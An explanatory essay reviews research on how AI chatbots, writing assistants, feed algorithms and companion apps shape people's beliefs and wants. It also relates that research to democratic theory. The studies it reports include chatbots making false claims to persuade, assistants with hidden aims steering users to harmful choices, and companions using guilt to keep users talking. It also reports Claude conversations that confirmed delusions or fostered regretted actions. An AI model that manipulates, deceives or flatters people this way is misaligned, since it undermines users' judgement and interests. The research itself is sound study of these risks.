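AI models seem to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information quickly. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of eight strategies. Telling models to present facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, as did *deep canvassing*, a technique canvassers use to change minds through extended personal conversation. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

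The researchers tested this explanation directly in the contest with human experts. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words at once, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it used about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A person who had the same facts and could type as fast might do as well as the AI.

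Personalisation added very little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's initial views and reasons, and trained other models on data that included people's age, gender and politics. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one. Lin and colleagues' chatbots also tailored their arguments to each voter's stated preferences, but this does not show that the tailoring made a difference.

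Other research on personalisation is mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people rated messages matching their political ideology as more persuasive and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But people may rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. The underlying dispute, according to the introduction to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, is whether different groups respond differently to the same message. If they don't, tailoring messages adds little.

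Argyle and colleagues' result for interactive messages conflicts with the *Science* study, which found that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. That difference was only about three points, so Argyle and colleagues' much smaller study could easily have missed it.

How developers train a model after its initial training may affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, but two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to choose the chatbot's replies by predicting which of at least 12 options would change someone's mind most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the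 older GPT-4o. Some chatbot developers already rank replies by how much users will probably like them, and would only need to change the score to rank them by persuasiveness instead.

People's beliefs about AI also affect how they respond to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their initial position. Some thought they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They apparently saw little point in arguing, since people in pilot studies had said that an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion.

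This suggests that telling people they are talking to an AI may not protect them from its influence. Giving them a specific reason to distrust it may reduce that influence more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economic policy. Its arguments were less persuasive to people who had first read a warning that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The warning made people less willing to accept views that most economists share.

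### False claims and corrected beliefs

In the *Science* study, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other strategies. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share. Vargiu and Nai report that in Lin and colleagues' study, chatbots made more false claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

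However, false claims don't seem to make these models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model runs short of good facts when it tries to produce a lot of them. People are also bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with human experts, whether participants thought their partner had lied had almost no relationship with how many of its claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So if a voter changes her mind after hearing 37 claims and feels better informed, that is poor evidence that she is better informed.

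The same method can correct beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand used AI conversations to argue people out of conspiracy theories and followed the effects for two months. The study measured people's beliefs, which became more accurate. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. In both cases the AI changes people's beliefs by arguing with them, so anyone who welcomes one kind of influence and objects to the other needs a standard besides the size of the effect.

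### From opinions to choices

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did as well as what they said. They ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, most of whom talked to a model that tried, without revealing its aim, to get them to sign a real petition. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

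Signing a petition is probably not stronger evidence of changed wants than a rating on a scale. The versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Giving people facts about the issue raised support more than nearly any other strategy but did the least to get them to sign, while helping them plan when and how they would act led more of them to sign. The AI also increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, while it increased support mainly among those who didn't. So the AI often got people to act on a want they already had.

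The contest with human experts included a similar test with money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave 21p more on average than a control group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7p more. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered people another chance to donate and detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

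Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to measuring wants in the strict sense, as a ranking of outcomes. In a randomised trial, 233 people considered three hypothetical problems, either about what to buy or about emotional difficulties such as conflicts with other people. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after talking to an AI assistant. Some people had a neutral assistant, some had one with a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and the rest had one with the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics.

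On emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking to the assistant with a hidden aim, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral one. On purchases, they switched in about 62% of cases with the hidden aim. Sabour and colleagues give both 28% and 36% for the neutral assistant. Adding psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched. Most people considered the manipulative assistants helpful. On purchases, 87% thought so of the one with only a hidden aim, and 79% of the one that also had psychological tactics.

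The neutral assistant often improved people's choices. People using it switched to the best option in 32% of purchase cases and 28% of emotional ones, compared with 5% and 12% for those using the assistant with a hidden aim. So people's preferences could be influenced in either direction. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the assistants may have mostly changed people's beliefs about the options, since someone who wants a worthless product after hearing that it is excellent still values getting a good one.

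### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence people just by suggesting how to finish their sentences. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, who asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and they were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

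In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested this on political questions in two experiments with 2,582 people. Someone writing about the death penalty might type "In my view", and the assistant would suggest that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US constitution. People who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That would be roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as far as the best chatbots move people by arguing openly.

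About three-quarters of those who used an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like the ones on commercial chatbots did not help. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, also failed, and that suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Its explanation is that users in effect write the biased views themselves, which psychologists know can change what people think. But Science News reports that people who accepted none of the suggestions also moved towards the assistant's position, so merely seeing the suggestions must have had some effect, perhaps by directing attention to some considerations and away from others.

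The researchers designed these assistants to be biased, so the experiments show what such a tool could do rather than what ordinary ones are doing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) also studies an openly opinionated assistant, treating it as an extreme case that makes the process easier to observe. But it points out that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to choose which examples and arguments to suggest.

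### Switching off and re-ranking feeds

The evidence on feeds is more realistic than the evidence on chatbots because it comes from people using their own accounts, but the effects are less consistent. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarization. Related experiments that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed reshared posts, also found no effects on polarization.

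Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* why switching an algorithm off may reveal so little. In the summer of 2023, they assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. This switched the algorithm on for some users, switched it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they already had.

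Switching it off had no detectable effect on political views. Switching it on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties. The questions about priorities come closest to measuring wants, while the others mix beliefs and attitudes.

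A likely reason for the difference is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so their feeds still reflected much of its influence. This would explain how the Meta researchers could find no effect even if the algorithm had shaped people's views years earlier, but it does not prove that the algorithm had done so. People who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may also differ from other users in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure.

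In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. Moving hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts down made people feel about two degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, while adding more of these posts made them feel about two and a half degrees colder. Most participants did not notice any effect on their experience of X. The researchers compare the change to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. The effect sounds larger in those terms mainly because such feelings usually change slowly.

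*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five alternative algorithms, including ones that promoted posts with appeal across party lines or added news from credible sources. Together, these reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small amount. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The browser extension that applied the algorithms worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which may have weakened the effects.

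Both experiments measured how people feel about other people, which may influence what they want but is not itself a want. They also give only limited support to the worry that algorithms can increase engagement by hardening people's views. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, readers clicked more once their views had hardened. In their field experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when they showed people more or fewer hostile posts. Stray and colleagues found that their less divisive feeds slightly reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X.

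### What follows about wants

AI can clearly change what people say they want on a particular issue, at least for a while. Much of this probably happens because their beliefs change, since AI is more persuasive when it makes more factual claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether people were weighing the claims or taking a long list of them as a sign of a strong case. In the second case, people may have changed their minds without learning much that mattered to the decision.

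There is much less evidence about values, because a changed rating doesn't show whether someone's values changed or only their beliefs. Party loyalty is probably the most deep-seated thing these experiments measured, and seven weeks of X's algorithm did not change it. That is mildly reassuring, but seven weeks is a short time to change a loyalty that may have lasted for decades.

None of these studies followed people for years. The longest measured the effect that remained ten months after one conversation, or the effects of altered feeds over six months. Most of the persuasion studies also paid people to pay attention to a chatbot, with nobody arguing for the other side. In ordinary life, people can end the chat, and they hear from friends and rival campaigns. But they may also consult the same AI repeatedly, which could renew an effect that would otherwise fade.

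In the town, 600 voters initially favored plan A, and the adviser needed to switch 101 of them. As a rough illustration, if 48% switched after one conversation, as in the contest with human experts, that would be 288 voters, although a few of them would have changed their answers anyway. If the switches then faded as much as the average effect did over five to ten months, only about 40 would remain, and A would win. So a single conversation could decide a vote held the next day but probably not one held the next year, though the town's adviser was still answering questions on polling day.

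## What happens when people rely on AI companions and advisers?

In randomised trials lasting three or four weeks, people who talked regularly to a warm or flattering AI became somewhat more eager to turn to it again, but their well-being did not measurably improve. There is much less evidence on whether long-term use also changes what people want for their families or their town.

### More than one conversation

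The effect of a single persuasive chat mostly fades within months, but someone who consults the same AI every day may hear the same view again before the effect fades, and may also come to trust the AI. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) draws on attachment theory, which holds that people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable. The paper notes that users needn't worry about annoying a chatbot by talking to it too often. People who feel safe tend to disclose more, which gives the AI more information for tailoring its advice, although tailoring added little in the persuasion experiments.

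Trust can also lead people to hand over a judgement. A persuasive message gives a voter reasons to weigh, but if she has relied on an adviser for years, she may ask it how to vote, and so vote for plan B without having thought about either plan. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 12 transcripts from users of AI companions that showed signs of harm. Users who confided in the chatbot, trusted it and deferred to it about their emotions also tended to depend on it, but such a small sample, chosen because it showed signs of harm, can't establish causation.

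According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), people usually start getting emotional support from AI by accident while using it for routine tasks, much as colleagues become friends. A good experience then makes them more likely to choose AI over a person the next time, an effect the paper calls *path dependence*.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people hand over their judgement. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. At the time of the study, two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

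The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. A conversation with an AI is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions. The definition does not depend on how many options a person has. A prisoner who understands his circumstances and acts on his own values is empowered in this sense, although on the counterfactual account he has no control over whether he stays in prison.

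The main example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead this person to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is really home to endangered species. Or the person might know the facts but, under pressure they don't notice, adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Finally, they might know and care about the forest but, because they are short of time, ask an AI to write their public comment, which then fails to express their position.

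To protect users' privacy, the researchers used automated tools to analyse the conversations. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. The second model also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. Other software then grouped similar cases and summarised them. The table gives the rates, using figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

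| What might be distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe potential for harm | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

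Actual harm to actions can be more common than severe potential for it because the last column also includes conversations that the model rated as moderate. Mild cases were much more common than severe ones, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Although severe cases are rare, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

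A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, reasonably suspected that classification errors alone could produce rates this low. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, it would make about 750 such errors in 1.5 million conversations, out of the roughly 1,140 it rated severe for beliefs. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this measure is too coarse to rule out such an error rate. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

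### Potential and actual harm

Most of these figures measure *potential* for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare it with a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls access to medicines and strongly influences how patients understand their own health, so the potential is always there. Whether a patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers to be in their best interest. A transcript can show that someone let Claude decide, but it rarely shows what they valued or what happened next.

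Some users later came back and said what had happened. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most people who had adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them kept believing them.

Regret reveals harm only if the person recognises it and says so in the same conversation. The researchers therefore think they have probably undercounted actual harm, although classification errors could also have inflated the count. The absence of distorted value judgements is also hard to interpret, because users would not report a shift in their judgement that they hadn't noticed.

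### Which values count as someone's own?

The definition depends on people having values that are authentically theirs. Sharma and colleagues think each person must discover these for themselves. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own, but the definition is hard to apply even if we set that disagreement aside.

In the forest example, we are told that the person came to favour economic needs because of pressure they didn't notice. Someone else might reach the same view because the AI pointed out how many of their neighbours were out of work, and the two transcripts could be almost identical. The researchers can't observe authenticity directly, so they rate conversations by whether the user asked for moral verdicts and the AI supplied them. This is a useful measure of how much judgement people delegate, but people can delegate a judgement and still get one that fits their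 values.

The researchers had the same difficulty when they used a model to grade answers to test prompts. The model sometimes gave different grades to otherwise identical advice because one version added a polite phrase like "but you know best". Such a phrase is unlikely to make much difference to whose values determine the decision.

The definition has a further problem if an AI changes the values themselves. Suppose the person talks to it for two years and really stops caring about forests. Their support for the development now fits their values, so they are no longer disempowered under the definition unless we use the values they held two years earlier. The researchers clearly worry about this kind of case, since they compare it to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades. But to count it as disempowerment, they would need to say which date's values matter, just as defenders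 of the counterfactual account must say which date's wants matter.

### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Users' approval fell below average when there were signs that they had actually made a value judgement or taken an action that didn't fit their values. This is partly because regret was one of the signs. Approval stayed above average even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. So approval is a poor way to detect false beliefs, and it can reveal regrettable actions only after people have taken them.

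People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, high approval matters because developers train models on such feedback. The researchers also tested a scoring model of the kind that Anthropic uses in training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. This is better than you'd expect from the users' ratings, but it means this part of training doesn't reliably discourage the behaviour.

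In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss vulnerable subjects, or fewer may have clicked to complain about simple failures as the models improved, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

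### Wanting an AI more while liking it less

To learn how a relationship with an AI affects people, researchers need to assign the relationship at random. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly *relationship-seeking*. The warmer versions expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user.

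In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. People who used the relationship-seeking versions felt more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. By the end of the study, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

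Across the whole study, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more will develop this pattern. But they measured "wanting" by people's sadness at the end of conversations. This sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness about an ending.

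People became most attached at a moderate relationship-seeking setting, and the strongest setting put them off. In tests of 100 leading models, the median one released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that peak. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections.

The rise in demand for companionship is small, but it is direct evidence that using AI companions can make people want more of them. If a company cited growing demand as proof that its companions give people what they want, it would be relying partly on demand that the companions had created. This is a small-scale example of self-ratifying control, which can happen without anyone intending it.

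### Staying after saying goodbye

Some companion apps also try to keep people talking when they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps, including Replika and Character.ai, responded with emotional pressure 37% of the time on average. This included making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something interesting to come, and describing grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so companions don't have to behave this way.

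The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 US adults who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing first, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement across the tactics, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who replied to the pressure, 75% repeated that they intended to leave.

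These people mostly still wanted to leave, so the tactics delayed them without changing their minds. The counterfactual account can detect this, because what happened no longer matched what they wanted. It would be less useful if months of similar pressure made someone feel that leaving was wrong. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that said they needed the user and asked for constant reassurance. Some companions claimed that only they, and not friends or family, could understand the user. The interviews show that this happens but not how often.

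### Loneliness and its causes

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

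We can't tell from the survey whether AI companions make people lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to seek them out, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may cause both loneliness and companion use. An experiment can separate these explanations by assigning some people to use AI and others not to.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or family for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, and the two-week group reported feeling more autonomous and competent.

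This is evidence that using AI causes some loneliness, but it isn't evidence about companions, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Participants also knew which group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no effect on loneliness, but it compared warm AI with cold AI, not with going without AI, so the two results don't conflict.

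*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults. They were assigned to discuss personal problems 12 times with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group that used no AI. By the end, people with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.5 compared with 5.7 on a seven-point scale).

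But they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not increase how much people blamed the other person in a conflict. So three weeks of flattery might make the retired man's children seem a little less rewarding to talk to, but there is no evidence yet that it would make him stop wanting them to visit. It is unknown whether a year of flattery would.

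### Good reasons to defer

Handing over a judgement can be sensible. Most people can't assess a drug's side effects as well as a doctor can, and a busy resident may have more important things to do than read two planning reports. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and say that deference disempowers people only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that don't fit their values. They also don't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, as when someone who uses GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. By the standard of virtual control, a resident who lets an adviser pick a plan for her can keep control as long as she would notice and step in if it started choosing badly. The people who kept believing conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed probably didn't meet that condition.

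Anthropic adds that the users in its study mostly took an active part. They asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and it told them. Some may have had a settled preference for deferring to Claude, which a defender of human control would have reason to respect. But many asked while in distress, and severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 of all conversations.

Companions may also help people find out what they value. Some people in the 12 cases in *From Reliance to Overreliance* used companions to understand themselves better or to grow as a person, even though the researchers had selected those cases because they showed signs of harm. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, said that reassurance from their companions had made them more confident and less anxious, though some also spent less time with friends.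 A good companion might ask the retired man why his children's visits upset him, and he might realise that he wanted to see them more often. The AI would then have changed what he wanted, and he might have good reason to be glad of the change.

None of these studies directly tested whether companions help people in this way. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since feeling understood by the flattering AI did not make people more willing to recognise the limits of their own views. An AI that questioned people might do better, but they may not choose to use it. When the researchers let 500 people briefly try all three styles, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

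## If all wants are shaped by something, is AI different?

AI differs from older influences on people's wants mostly in degree. But a single AI system can push more people in the same direction, and that difference may be large enough to decide who controls an outcome.

The retired man's parents, his teachers and forty years of television had helped shape his wants before he used the companion app. Political parties and a local newspaper had helped shape what the town's residents wanted. If people lose control over outcomes whenever something outside them shapes their wants, nobody has ever had control, so AI can't take it away. Chin and colleagues report that some critics reject the idea of losing control to AI on the grounds that humanity never had control.

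Democratic theorists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Elections are meant to carry out the will of the people, but politicians spend much of their time trying to change it.

### Schumpeter's manufactured will

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought the problem was fatal to the usual picture of democracy, in which the people decide issues by electing representatives to carry out their will. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book, he argued that this picture requires citizens to have definite wants and to form them independently of pressure groups and propaganda. He thought they did neither on most national questions. He argued that the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge, so organised groups can shape or even create the will of the people. He concluded that the popular will in politics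 is largely "not a genuine but a manufactured will".

Schumpeter compared this to advertising, but thought that consumers were better protected than voters. A picture of a pretty girl can't keep up the sales of a bad cigarette in the long run, because smokers find out that it is bad. Voters can rarely try out a policy without much risk, or tell afterwards what it caused. Facts don't necessarily help them either. Schumpeter described selective information, even when correct, as "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth". That description would fit an adviser that won a majority by choosing which true arguments to mention.

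He thought a want could have an outside cause and still be genuine. Shoemakers' campaigns may have helped create the desire for shoes, but he considered that desire genuine and thought long experience of buying shoes had made it more sensible. In a footnote he conceded that even genuine wants result from past influences, including propaganda, and that the distinction between genuine and fake wants is hard to apply. His examples suggest that a want is more genuine if experience can correct it. He also expected people to have more definite wants about local affairs, where a grocer may hold a defensible view on street cleaning or town halls. So the town's residents should be harder to manipulate over a piece of land than over foreign policy.

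For Schumpeter, democracy means only that people can accept or refuse the politicians who offer to rule them. If he was right that politicians already manufacture the popular will, an AI that manufactured it would only be taking over from them.

### Disch on unleaded petrol

Like Schumpeter, the political scientist Lisa Disch thinks that politicians help create the popular will, but she regards this as part of their job. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she argues that political scientists who worry about voters' unstable preferences should question their own expectations of democracy before they blame the voters.

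In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch gives the example of unleaded petrol. Most Americans in the 1970s were not worried about lead in their fuel, but other people were, and they persuaded the public to pay more for petrol without it. Disch doubts that large numbers of people often organise without this kind of help. Those who do tend to be the wealthiest, when they think their property is under threat, so a democracy that responded only to unprompted wants would mostly serve the rich.

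She describes a *constituency paradox*. People want to control their representatives, but they also want representatives to show them possibilities they hadn't imagined. Representatives who do their job well try to change the same wishes they are expected to obey.

On this view, popular control cannot require wants that no representative helped to form. But if representatives create the interests they represent, it is hard to say how they could betray those interests. Disch treats staged deception as unacceptable. She cites an account of the Iraq war in which American and British leaders presented the search for weapons as a way of deciding whether to fight, when they had already decided to. She objects to the pretence that the question was still open.

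A company that secretly favoured plan B while offering the town a neutral comparison would be on the wrong side of Disch's line. An adviser that pointed out a flood risk nobody had considered would be more like the campaigners against lead. The line is less helpful for an adviser whose training happened to make it lean towards B, because nobody is staging anything.

### How far voters follow their parties

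*How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) measured how much parties change their supporters' views. In 2010 and 2011, several Danish parties, including the prime minister's, surprised observers by backing two welfare reforms. One halved a widely used unemployment insurance programme, and the other abolished a popular early retirement scheme. The researchers surveyed the same people before and after each announcement. Supporters of a party that changed its position moved by around 15 percentage points compared with similar people whose party had not, and some went from opposing the cuts to supporting them.

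That shift is at least as large as the one persuasive chatbots typically produce in one conversation, although the measures are not identical. It also happened in ordinary politics, where people could hear the other side.

Party loyalty can pull people in either ideological direction. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used both liberal and conservative policy statements that Donald Trump had made. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, many people moved to support a policy when they learned that Trump supported it, whether it was liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him.

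But there are limits to this loyalty:

- In another Danish study, *Party over Pocketbook?*, Slothuus and Bisgaard again found large effects, but parties did not lead people to go against their own self-interest.
- *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* found that Republicans were less likely to follow Trump in a liberal direction on issues they considered personally important.
- *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues. People were about as open to a message when their own party's leader disagreed with it. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, explains that they treated the leader's view and the arguments as two separate pieces of evidence.

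So parties have a lot of influence over what their supporters want, but they can't make them want just anything.

### Influence and domination

In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Ingham (2016) argues that people can control policy even if Schumpeter was right about them. He imagines an autocrat who asks an adviser how a policy would affect unemployment. The adviser can convince him of anything about its effects. On the counterfactual account of control, which Ingham accepts, the autocrat still controls whether the policy goes ahead. If he lacked that control, the adviser would have no reason to manipulate him. By the same reasoning, voters can control policy regardless of how their collective will was formed.

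Ingham accepts that this kind of control can be worth much less to people who are manipulated. Someone who knows nothing about finance may have full control of his investments, but if a self-serving adviser talks him into bad ones, he has lost control over when he can retire. Likewise, a town could get the plan it chose but have no control over whether its houses flood, because its adviser misled it about the site.

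If the autocrat's adviser could make him want any policy at all, this would be self-ratifying control, and Ingham agrees that the adviser would then control policy. Ingham concludes that the people rule only if they control policy and no person or group has *dominating control* over public opinion.

Parents, schools and advertisers all influence wants, but none of them can normally make a majority want whichever outcome they choose. This is the best answer to the claim that people never had any control. Ingham gives two reasons why parties can't do it either. First, supporters learn something about a policy from their party's position only while they believe that the position follows from the party's principles. If a conservative party suddenly backed a massive expansion of welfare, many supporters would stop trusting its judgement on welfare. Second, rival parties pull their supporters in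 different directions, so even if each dominated its own side, neither would control the majority.

Both protections are weaker against an AI adviser. Most voters know roughly what a party stands for, and notice when it changes position. Few people know why a chatbot favours one plan, which makes it harder to notice when the reason changes. Whether the influences of rival AI systems would cancel out depends on how similar the systems are.

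### Targets, tailoring and feedback

Developers train AI towards a measured target, such as users' approval. Advertisers do something similar when they keep the adverts that sell and drop the rest. Parents are less like this, since most hope their child will make up her own mind about many things, and no single number measures how well they did. AI training speeds up the search for what works and, as the simulated recommenders showed, can find a way to influence people that nobody designed. There may then be nobody who intended the influence and could answer for it, but slow trial and error in advertising can have the same result, so the difference is one of degree.

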